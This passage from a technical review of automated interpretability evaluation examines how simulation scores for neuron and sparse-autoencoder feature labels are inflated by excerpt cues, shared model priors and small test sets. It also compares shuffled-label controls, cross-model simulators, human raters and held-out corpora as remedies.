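$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Suppose every inactive excerpt has four marks and only 6% of the active ones do. The distance is then 0.94, and the best rule that counts marks gets 0.97. If the marks in both kinds of excerpt came from the same distribution, no such rule could do better than chance on average. Copying the marks of a randomly chosen active excerpt onto each inactive one would make the distributions match. Chen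 derived this remedy but didn't build or test it.

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the software's code, because the stored runs don't record which tokens were marked. Chen also had to infer which version of the software Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive excerpts were scattered at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models on individual runs would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule's result is safer because it doesn't depend on the positions of the marks.

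Other pipelines have different cues. Neuronpedia's newer runs on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores close to chance on them, at 0.552. The counting rule still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, though this comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same token position in inactive items. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, shows its passages without marks, so rules based on marks can't be applied to it.

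These results don't show that the language models used the cues. A model that fully used them would have scored about as well as the rules, but the models scored far lower. Chen checked three models on the items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each model. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active excerpts that had no mark on the centre, and rejected all five inactive excerpts that had one. This suggests that they didn't rely on the centre cue, although 16 items are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They did better on features where the counting rule did better, but this could also be because some features are easier to recognize.

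### Scores on text without the position cue

Chen then built a test without the position cue. For 49 of the Neuronpedia features, Chen ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cut out 64-token windows. About half the windows contained an activation at a random distance from the start, and the rest were random text. On these windows, the best rule that predicts activity at the same position for every feature scored 0.015.

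Most of the scores came from Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen also tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, using OpenAI's original method of reading off predictions.

| Test | Simulator | Right label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural windows, 49 features | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Natural windows, 49 features | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
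| OpenAI's passages, 400 neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |

Jev did better with the right label on 46 of the 49 features in the natural windows, and Llama did better on 41, which is strong evidence that the simulators' predictions depend on the labels. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from the within-passage part, so Jev was mostly picking out tokens and not just recognizing the right kind of passage. Llama's result is weaker than it looks, because Llama couldn't reliably beat predicting the single best position, which Chen found for each feature using the true activations.

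Jev seems to have made little use of the simple cues available in OpenAI's passages without the right label. A rule that uses only the order of the passages scores 0.227, while Jev with a shuffled label scores 0.017. Jev led GPT-4 by 0.037 on these neurons, mostly because of the between-passage part, but had no detectable lead by rank correlation. Chen can't rule out that Jev's training data included OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023. The natural windows don't have this problem, since nobody had published their activations before.

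The control can also detect a simulator that ignores labels. Chen tested two smaller open models of the same type as Jev on the 400 neurons, and they scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled labels.

Removing labels is a different test from shuffling them. Chen trained a small text model, with 22.7 million parameters, on the Neuronpedia excerpts of 360 features, to predict which tokens were active. On 100 new features it scored 0.526. Chen then retrained the model with every label blank, and it still scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The second model had no information about which feature it was predicting, so it must have learned what activations in these excerpts usually look like. The position of the peak is an obvious candidate for what it learned.

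The shuffled-label control did not reveal how much can be scored without a label. The model trained with labels kept only 31% of its score when given a shuffled one, probably because the wrong label misled it. A model that has learned to rely on labels, when given the label "dragons", will predict little activity in a text about tax law, even if it could have predicted the activity quite well without a label. With a blank label the same model kept just 12%, probably because its training included no blank labels. The shuffled-label control therefore estimates how much the background contributes when the simulator is using a label. Measuring how much a simulator could have scored with no label requires explanation-free rules or a model trained without labels.

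### Whether the cues change the ranking of features

Cues that raise every feature's score equally would do little harm to a researcher who only wants to rank features by label quality. Chen tested whether the centre cue distorted the ranking of the 49 features, using a decision rule written in advance. Jev had scored each feature on both the Neuronpedia excerpts and the natural windows. Chen would have concluded that the cue was distorting the ranking on the excerpts if that ranking had been closer to the ranking by the centre rule than to the ranking on natural windows.

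The result went against that conclusion. The excerpt scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the natural-window scores and 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. Chen concluded that the scores track how the excerpts were cut, but that harm to the ranking was "not shown".

The test could have missed a moderate distortion. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences in known proportions, it flagged a distortion only once the centre rule's weight reached about 0.6. The test also used only one simulator and one sparse autoencoder, and Chen says that failing to find harm doesn't show there is none.

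Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the natural windows, with a drop for 44 of the 49 features. On the excerpts, a rule that predicts activity only on the centre token scored about 0.72, well above both Jev and Llama. The two sets also differ in passage length and in the share of inactive text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. Even so, it would be unwise to compare scores from different pipelines, or to call a score such as 0.5 good or bad without knowing what a simple rule scores on the same items.

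### Simulators that predict a classifier

In a related kind of test, simulators do very well without any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns a profession to a short biography or decides whether a film review is positive. The simulator could receive examples of the classifier's decisions, along with an explanation of how the classifier works, such as a list of the concepts it relies on or highlighted words.

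The test was balanced so that the classifier was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half. A simulator that always answered the underlying question correctly would therefore score 0.5. Simulators given only a task description and the class names, with no explanation or examples, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all of its correct answers.

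Explanations added little to the scores. Concept-based explanations usually raised them by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators, while the fourth did worse with explanations than without them. On film reviews, the simulators mostly answered the question themselves, agreeing with the true answer more than 90% of the time and with the classifier only about half the time. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

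One remedy is to replace the class names with codes such as "Class_0", so that a simulator can't use prior knowledge about a class such as "surgeon". Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations for revealing which name belongs to which code. They made up an explanation that gave only this mapping and no information about how the classifier worked, and it beat every real explanation method they tested.

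These results don't carry over directly to simulation scoring. A classifier is trained to get the right answer, so anyone who can do the task can predict much of its behaviour. A neuron has no such answer, and a simulator can't work out from a passage which of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons it should be predicting. Without a label, it can only guess at what neurons in general do. This is probably why simulators could score above 0.7 without explanations in the classifier study, but close to zero with shuffled labels when predicting neurons. The simulators in the classifier study also had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning on familiar kinds of task. Explanations might have more influence with larger models or less familiar tasks.

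### What a shuffled label removes

If a simulator scores as well with shuffled labels as with the right ones, its scores provide no information about the labels. A large gap between the two scores is harder to interpret. It shows that the simulator's predictions fit a feature better with the right label than with other labels, but a label can produce this improvement in more than one way.

The label "years", for the feature that is active on four-digit numbers, easily passes the control and gets credit for its whole score of 0.79 on the history text. Some of that credit is deserved, because "years" directs the simulator to numbers. The rest comes from the models' shared expectation that a number in a history book is a year. Replacing the word removes both the true content and the expectation, so the control can't separate them. Similarly, if both models take "bridges" to mean conjunctions,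 replacing the word also removes that unusual meaning.

The shuffled-label control therefore tests for only one of the three routes to an undeserved score, prediction without the label. Chen's drop from 0.331 to 0.013 when the labels were shuffled is good evidence that this route contributed little to Jev's scores on natural text. The drop would be much the same if a fair number of the 49 labels were wrong in the way that "years" is.

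The control is stricter if the wrong labels come from features that are active on similar text, such as "names of battles" and "titles of rulers" for the history passages. The simulator's general expectations about history then contribute to the wrong labels' scores too, so the original label gets credit only for what distinguishes it from them. But "years" would still do well against these labels, because none of them refers to numbers.

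## Using a different model as simulator

Shuffling labels can't reveal when the explainer and simulator share an unusual reading of a label, such as taking "bridges" to mean conjunctions. The usual precaution is to have one model write the label and a different model use it to predict the feature's activations.

How well a different simulator reduces the effect of shared priors depends on what it still has in common with the explainer. The reduction is also hard to check, since the second simulator may produce lower scores simply because it is worse at predicting activations.

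### Three requirements for a simulator

Oikarinen and Weng argued for this precaution when they adapted simulation scoring to image classification networks. They required a simulator to predict how active any concept expressed in words is in any image, to be a different model from the explainer, and to be "human aligned", meaning that its predictions resemble those a person would make.

They gave two reasons for the second requirement. An explainer might use a code that people can't interpret, or it might have misunderstood a concept. In either case, the label could still score well if the simulator shared the code or the misunderstanding.

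Their method makes such an error more likely than OpenAI's does. Each label in their system is a weighted list of concepts, such as one that begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". The explainer is SigLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches an image. It estimates the probability that each of many concepts is present in each image, and a search then finds the few concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activations from those probabilities. The search therefore fits the label to the way SigLIP matches words to images. If SigLIP gives "dog" a high probability in images of ponies, the search may choose "dog" for a neuron that responds to ponies, and scoring the label with SigLIP would repeat the error.

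A second SigLIP model is the simulator. It estimates the probability that each listed concept appears in a new image, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. If it gives 0.1 for snowmobile, 0.9 for ski and 0.2 for sled, the three terms above add up to about 3.0.

The explainer is the version called ViT-L-16-384 and the simulator is the more powerful SO400M-14-384. They are different models, as the second requirement demands, but they belong to the same family. Both also get their probabilities from the same formula:

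$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(a\,E_T(c)\cdot E_I(x) + ab\big)$$

Here $E_T(c)$ and $E_I(x)$ are the model's numerical representations of the phrase and the image, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants $a$ and $b$ separately for each model so that its probabilities would match human labels from the ImageNet image collection as closely as possible. They used the same labels for both models.

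This tuning serves the third requirement but works against the second, because two models that both match human judgment will also match each other. That does no harm when the explainer misuses a word, since a simulator closer to human usage will expose the error. But the tuning doesn't remove an expectation that both models share, such as that four-digit numbers are years.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested a version that replaces the explainer's probabilities with human annotations of the images. SigLIP's errors can't affect labels made this way, though annotators' errors still can.

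### Crossing explainers with simulators

Suppose a researcher scores model A's labels with A as the simulator, then switches to model B, and the average score falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The drop could mean that A had an unfair advantage with its own labels, or that B is a worse simulator. One way to separate the two is to have both models label the same features, then have both simulate activations from every label.

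| Labels written by | Simulated by A | Simulated by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With A as the simulator, A's labels lead B's by 0.12. With B as the simulator, the lead is zero. If A's labels were simply better, they should have the same lead in both columns. A same-model advantage would make the lead larger in the first column, where A simulates its own labels, and smaller in the second, where B does. Writing $r_{ij}$ for the score when model $i$ writes the label and model $j$ simulates it, the advantage is half the difference between the two leads:

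$$\delta = \frac{(r_{AA}-r_{BA})-(r_{AB}-r_{BB})}{2} = \frac{0.12-0}{2} = 0.06$$

This equals (0.60 + 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.48)/2. Differences in skill cancel because each model appears once as explainer and once as simulator in both the added and the subtracted scores. If the two models don't benefit equally, the result is the average of their advantages.

In the table, the same-model advantage accounts for 0.06 of the original 0.10 drop, and A's greater skill as a simulator accounts for the other 0.04. A researcher who only switched from A to B would have overestimated the bias.

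The calculation assumes that a simulator's skill adds the same amount to every label's score, which may be false. A strong explainer might write detailed labels that only a strong simulator can apply. A's labels would then lose more than B's when B simulates them, even if neither model had a private understanding of any word. A third model, C, about as capable as A but from another developer, would help test this. If A's labels score as well with C as with A, A's apparent advantage in simulating its own labels probably came from skill.

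More seriously, the calculation does not detect priors that A and B share. Suppose both models have a prior that numbers in history books are years, and it raises all four scores by 0.20. Without it, the scores would be 0.40, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.30, and the formula would still give 0.06. The full crossed test can therefore show that two models have no private advantage with their own labels even when a large shared prior raises every score in the table.

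Noise can also easily hide an effect of this size. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changing only the random draw of example passages moved the average simulation score for one subject model from −0.12 to 0.52. All four combinations would therefore need to use the same features and passages.

### Three cells out of four

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares three simulators on the same labels, and separately compares labels from different explainers. The median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as simulator, 0.29 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, and 0.26 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

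The paper doesn't say which model wrote the labels in the first comparison or which one simulated in the second. It was probably the larger Llama in both cases, since the paper used it by default in both roles. Its medians and quartiles are also identical in the two comparisons, as they would be if both included the same run. On that assumption, three of the four cells are known:

| Labels written by | Simulated by Llama 70B | Simulated by Claude |
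|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 0.30 | not reported |

If neither model had an advantage with its own labels, the missing score would be about 0.30 + 0.33 − 0.29 = 0.34. A clearly higher score would suggest a same-model advantage. This estimate is rough because medians don't add exactly as means do and the simulation scores cover only 100 features.

Even without the missing score, the result is some evidence against the idea that using one model in both roles greatly inflates scores. Replacing Llama with Claude, a simulator from another company, raised the median from 0.29 to 0.33, so any advantage Llama had with its own labels was smaller than Claude's advantage in skill.

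### Same labels, different writers

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied the explainer instead, using Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, small commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. One sentence in the appendix calls the scorer a "different model", but the rest of the paper names Gemini Flash. The subject models were Apertus-8B and the very small Pythia-160M.

Gemini's labels scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini's on both subject models, but they should have scored higher if Gemini had a large advantage with its own labels. The Llama result above also suggests there is no large advantage, as does the re-run of OpenAI's prompts by Lee and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 simulated labels from both GPT-4 and itself.

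| Simulator | Score with its own labels | Score with another model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 (GPT-4) |
| Llama 70B | 0.29 | 0.30 (Claude) |
| Gemini Flash, on Pythia | 0.740 | 0.753 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Gemini Flash, on Apertus | 0.672 | 0.709 (GPT-4o-mini) |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because the features, test passages and scoring prompts differ. Within each row, the simulator did no better with its own labels than with the other model's. A large same-model advantage is therefore unlikely, unless the other model's labels were better by enough to hide it. That is quite possible for GPT-4, which was much more capable than GPT-3.5. It is less likely for GPT-4o-mini, which was chosen as roughly equal to Gemini Flash, although GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer labels. Limiting both explainers' labels to ten words lowered their simulation scores on Apertus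 and made little difference on Pythia.

Average scores can hide large changes for individual features. To measure these, the paper uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The agreement measure would be 1 if each feature got the same score from both explainers' labels. For simulation scoring, it was 0.57 on Pythia (confidence interval 0.36–0.73) and 0.44 on Apertus (0.25–0.62), and both intervals are wide. The published overlap figures imply that only four of the ten highest-scoring features on Pythia, and three of ten on Apertus, were the same under both explainers.

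Two explainers often write different labels for a feature, and a good test should score a better label higher, so these changes don't measure bias. But a researcher who picks the best-explained features for further study will get a rather different set depending on which model wrote the labels. Detection was more stable, at 0.75 and 0.85.

### Rewording the label

If a label's score depends on wording that has a private meaning for the explainer and simulator, rewording the label should lower the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* had Gemini Flash write three paraphrases of each label and scored them all on the same passages. On Pythia, the average simulation score fell only from 0.670 for the original labels to between 0.634 and 0.649 for the paraphrases. On Apertus, the original labels averaged 0.492 and the paraphrases between 0.482 and 0.501.

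Gemini Flash was both the paraphraser and the scorer, and the paper acknowledges that biases shared by the two roles could make the scores look too stable. For example, a model that interprets "bridges" as conjunctions might paraphrase it as "spans" and interpret that the same way. A smaller test on Pythia therefore used GPT-4o-mini to write the paraphrases.

| Paraphraser | Reliability of simulation | Reliability of detection |
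|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.860 (0.783–0.930) | 0.824 (0.699–0.895) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 (0.685–0.884) | 0.868 (0.784–0.916) |

Reliability is again the intraclass correlation, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets. For simulation, it was lower with the outside paraphraser, as we would expect if some private wording had been lost. But the intervals overlap a good deal, and for detection, reliability was higher with the outside paraphraser. Most of the score probably remains after another company's model changes the wording, so private codes can account for little of it.

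Paraphrasing a label does not help against an expectation that the explainer and simulator share. "Years", "calendar years" and "the year in which something happened" are equally wrong for a feature that is active on four-digit numbers.

### How independent two models are

A second simulator is an independent check only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

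Poché and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from experiments in which simulators predicted a text classifier's outputs. Three models from different developers (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4) made the same prediction about 85% of the time. They could have agreed because they shared mistakes or because they were all right. If two simulators each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Showing that models share mistakes requires looking at the questions that at least one of them gets wrong.

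In another of their results, simulators reproduced many of the classifier's mistakes on several datasets, even without explanations or examples. The simulators were trained separately from the classifier and had no information about it, so they must have made many of their own mistakes on the same items. Some of those items were probably ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset.

Poché and colleagues didn't test feature labels. Mistakes in applying a label might be more varied than mistakes in judging whether a film review is positive, though probably not for a label like "years".

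Using more simulators helps less when their mistakes are correlated. If $n$ simulators are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their predictions reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent simulators would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With three simulators and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 3/2 = 1.5. Adding more simulators at that correlation can never raise it above 2.

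Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, reporting their results separately and favouring the better models. Separate results are especially useful for finding shared readings. If a label scores 0.8 with one simulator and 0.2 with another, an average of 0.5 hides the disagreement. Someone who sees both scores has a reason to read the label and check how each simulator applied it.

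### People as simulators

People can judge labels instead of a second language model. OpenAI's contractors did so in 2023, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later did the same for sparse autoencoder features. In that later study, people rated 81 labels against 700 passages in total, with at least five per label. The scale ran from 1, for a label unrelated to the text, to 4, for a label that describes the activation of the tokens.

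The rank correlation between these ratings and the simulation scores was 0.60. Fuzzing scores correlated more strongly with the ratings, at 0.69, and detection scores about as strongly, at 0.59. So labels that score well in simulation tend to make sense to people, and a code that only language models can interpret can't explain most of the differences between scores.

A simulator has to predict which tokens are active, while the wording of the top rating suggests that the raters could see them. A person who sees the label "years" next to a passage in which the feature is active on the size of an army can spot the mismatch. Someone predicting activations from the label alone would mark the years and miss the army's size, as a language model would. People are therefore more useful for judging labels against real activations than for replacing the simulator, provided they see passages where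 the label fails.

People also wrote labels for 100 features, which allows another check for a same-model advantage. With a language model as the simulator, the human labels had a median score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's labels and 0.29 for the larger Llama's. The middle half of the human labels scored between 0.32 and 0.39, and the middle half of Llama's between 0.28 and 0.32. On detection and fuzzing, the human labels scored about the same as both models' labels.

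A human writer and a language model share no private code, so these scores can't depend on one. The result also shows that a label written by a person can score well with a language model as simulator. But human labels don't protect against shared expectations, since a person might well write "years" too.

### When a lower score means a worse simulator

A drop in score under a new simulator may not always reflect the removal of a bias. For any label to score well, the explainer and simulator must use words in the same way and share some background knowledge. The label "names of organic solvents" will score badly if the simulator has no knowledge of chemistry, even if the label is accurate.

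The simulator comparison supports this argument. On the same labels, the smaller Llama scored 0.26, the larger Llama 0.29 and Claude 0.33, the order one would expect from their general ability. Both Llamas come from the same developer, so the smaller one's lower score can hardly be due to a more independent background.

Claude's higher scores also seem to reflect real skill. The paper compared simulation scores with fuzzing scores for 100 features. The rank correlation was 0.69 with the larger Llama as simulator and 0.75 with Claude. The fuzzing judge was apparently Llama in both cases, so if the agreement had come mainly from using the same model for both tests, switching the simulator to Claude should have reduced it.

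Poché and colleagues found a similar case with a fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't show the small gains from explanations that the other three did. It also matched the classifier's outputs less often, and they suggest limited capability may be part of the reason. A researcher who wanted the most independent simulator might have chosen this one because its results were so different, even though it was probably the weakest of the four.

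Sometimes a label omits information that any simulator would need. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, one feature's label describes web addresses that contain query parameters (the part of an address that carries a specific request). The label scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. A fuzzing judge only has to recognize that the marked text is part of a web address, while a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify them.

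A simulator that shares the explainer's priors is likely to have an advantage when a label is incomplete. If the explainer left out a detail that those priors make likely, this simulator might fill it in correctly, while a different model might fill in something else. The higher score would then overstate how much information the label contains, but the different model's lower score wouldn't show that the label is false. Adding the missing detail and scoring the label again with both simulators would show whether the label was incomplete or false.

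Researchers could also test a new simulator on artificial features whose correct labels they know, such as one that is active on every comma or on every word after "not". If the new simulator matches the old one on these features but scores much lower on the explainer's labels, the lower scores are less likely to be due to the new simulator being weaker in general. Some of the artificial features would have to be difficult, since almost any model can identify commas.

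### When the subject model explains itself

A same-model advantage is harder to interpret when the explainer is also the subject model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* mentions a low-compute method in which the subject model labels its own features. Researchers ask the model what a placeholder word means and insert the feature's activation at that word's position. The model's continuation is the label.

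As explainer, the subject model can draw on the effect that the feature has on its own processing, while an outside explainer infers the feature's meaning from example passages. If the subject model's labels scored higher than an outsider's, the reason might be this privileged access and not a shared prior. The crossed test can help distinguish these explanations. Labels that contain real information about the feature should also score well with outside simulators, while labels that depend on the subject model's idiosyncratic use of words should score well only when the subject model simulates them.

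Another problem with using the subject model as the simulator is that the feature under study activates inside the model on the same tokens where the model is supposed to predict activation. Its predictions might then be right partly because of the feature itself and not the label. A model may not be able to use its internal activations this way, but a shuffled-label control would give some warning if it did, because its predictions would stay fairly accurate with the wrong label. Using a different model as the simulator avoids this problem, regardless of how similar the two models' expectations are.

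## Scoring on contexts the explainer did not see

A second simulator can't reveal an expectation it shares with the explainer, but different text might. The other usual remedy is therefore to score a label on held-out contexts, passages that the explainer did not see when writing it.

In most of machine learning, held-out data catches models that have memorized their training examples, but a one-sentence label can't contain much memorized detail. If the explainer and simulator both expect a feature to match a familiar concept, unseen passages help only if they contain tokens where the feature's activation differs from what that concept would predict.

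"Held out" can mean several kinds of test, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test passages | Can the familiar concept and the feature come apart there? |
|---|---|
| Unseen passages from the feature's top activations | Seldom, because the explainer's examples came from the same place |
| Passages with weaker activations | Yes, if the feature also responds to something else less strongly |
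| Random text | Yes, but a small sample will rarely include a case |
| Text from another corpus | Yes, if the concept and the feature's real trigger occur together less often there |
| Near misses, which fit the label but leave the feature inactive | Always, but they only expose labels that are too broad |
| Passages that activate a similar feature instead | Yes, whether the label is too broad or too narrow, if a similar feature exists |

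### Unseen passages from the top

Scoring a label on more passages from the top of the activation range is a good way to catch errors caused by an unrepresentative sample. If a feature responds to any sport but the explainer's five passages all came from cricket reports, the next five will probably include some football, and the label "cricket" will score badly. But this test will miss a wrong concept that fits nearly all of the feature's strong activations, because it will fit the next five passages too.

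Some test passages are not new to the explainer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes its test text as held out, but according to its appendix, the ten most strongly activating passages serve both as the explainer's examples and as the active items in detection scoring.

### Weaker activations

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated that neuron.

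| Most strongly activating images | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

A label could describe a neuron's top 100 images perfectly and still leave out more than 98% of the neuron's effect, even though each of those images matters about eight times as much as an average image. Weaker activations can also reflect a different concept. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

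These percentages probably don't apply to sparse autoencoder features. Such a feature is exactly zero on nearly all text, so setting it to zero there changes nothing, and its whole effect comes from a small share of tokens. But a feature can respond to different things at different strengths.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested this on more than 500 features. The explainer received 40 passages: the most strongly activating ones, a random sample of all activating ones, or a sample spread evenly over the activation range. Every label was then scored on the same mix of ten activating passages from each tenth of the range and 100 inactive ones.

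| Explainer's examples | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Even spread over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51, so the choice of examples made only a small difference to the typical feature's score. But the labels led to different errors. Those written from the passages with the strongest activations were the best at ruling out inactive text, but their accuracy fell fastest as activations got weaker. The paper notes that a test on only those passages would not have shown this decline.

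For some features the difference was large. When shown one feature's strongest passages, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When shown a random sample, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The detection score was 0.74 for the narrower label and 0.93 for the wider one. The feature probably responds at least partly to the word's spelling, and the explainer had named the familiar concept behind the strongest examples. Of the published examples, this comes closest to a real case of a misleading expectation.

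Wider sampling can also produce a worse label. For a feature about food and leftovers, a label written from the strongest passages scored 0.89 in detection. A random sample produced a vague label about words before or after prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. So it may be better to write labels from strong activations, but researchers should still test them on the whole range.

### Random text

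Weaker activations can show that a label is too narrow, but text on which the feature is inactive is needed to show that it is too broad. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* criticizes simulation scoring for traditionally using only activating text. Top-and-random sets include other text, but usually just a few passages.

*Recall* is the share of the feature's activations that the label predicts, and *precision* is the share of the label's predictions that are correct. A test made up mostly of activating text rewards recall but barely measures precision. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues (2025) with formalizing this "recall bias" for tests like detection.

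The size of the problem depends on how rare the feature is. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and a model using its label accepts 90% of the active passages and 1% of the inactive ones.

| Test | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active and 100 inactive passages | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 passages of ordinary text | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

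The label looks excellent on the balanced test, yet on ordinary text more than nine out of ten predictions made from it are wrong.

A few random passages will usually miss these errors. If a label wrongly accepts 1% of inactive passages, a random sample of five will contain no wrong acceptances 95% of the time, and a sample of 100 will contain none 37% of the time. Random text is a fair test because label and feature disagree in it as often as they do in normal use, but measuring the rate of disagreement takes thousands of passages.

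### Another corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), published two years before simulation scoring was introduced, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described the danger of relying on one corpus. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to represent one clear concept in one corpus and a different one in another.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* provides newer evidence from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One experiment used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders had been trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and GitHub code. A second experiment used only the Pile and made five random draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest. For comparison, the paper also tested paraphrased labels while keeping the passages the same.

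The measure is again the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when features keep their scores from one test to the next. Suppose three features score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on one test set. The table gives three possible results on a second set.

| Second test | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same scores | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Every score 0.4 lower | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.38 |
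| A different order | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

The measure falls when features change rank or when every score shifts by the same amount. It can be negative if scores for the same feature vary more than chance would predict, given the differences between features.

For simulation scoring, the paper found:

| What changed | Label | Test passages | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | New | New | 0.03 | 0.16 |
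| Random draw | New | New | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Wording | Reworded | Same | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A feature's old score barely predicted its score on new passages. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw of passages overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

The high values for rewording don't show that the scores are accurate. Every version of a label was scored on the same passages, so a feature that happened to get easy passages scored higher with every wording than it otherwise would have.

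The experiment didn't test whether labels that fit the text they came from fail elsewhere, as "years" would in a parts catalogue, because the explainer wrote a new label for each corpus. One feature in Apertus got a label about headings and titles on the Pile, where it scored 0.68, and a label about assembly language on GitHub, where it scored 0.82. At least one of these labels must be incomplete, yet both scored well on their own corpus. Scoring the headings label on the GitHub code would have tested whether it works outside the Pile.

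### Why a score can drop on new text

Even when the label stays the same, a lower score on new text could reflect noise rather than bias in the old score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections, so a change of subject matter is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

One Pythia feature shows the noise clearly. The explainer gave it the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five draws, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The paper concludes that the test passages caused the difference.

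Some of this noise may come from the procedure and not from the features. The average scores for the five draws were:

| Subject model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The draws rank in the same order on both models, though the two models have entirely different features, so something that affected every feature in a draw must have moved the averages. Perhaps each draw used the same positions in the activation ranking for every feature, in the same order, and the simulator tended to give higher numbers to passages early in the list. This is a guess, but it would explain how the average over more than 150 features could be negative, which poor labels alone would not explain.

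These shifts account for only part of the low reliability. A rough adjustment for them, based on the published means and standard deviations, gives a reliability of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The small number of passages is probably a bigger problem. Under the printed prompt, the simulator gives one number per passage, so the score may be a correlation over as few as ten numbers. Predictions unrelated to the real activations would then produce scores with a standard deviation of about 1/√9 ≈ 0.33, and the standard deviations within the draws range from 0.21 to 0.35. All ten passages also come from the feature's 100 strongest, so the simulator has to rank strong activations against one another, which is much harder than telling active text from inactive text.

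A score can also drop because the feature does something different in the new text. A Pythia feature in the same paper got a label about bacteria and infection from the Pile and one about computer viruses from GitHub. A label that mentions only bacteria would score poorly on code but might still describe the feature well in medical writing.

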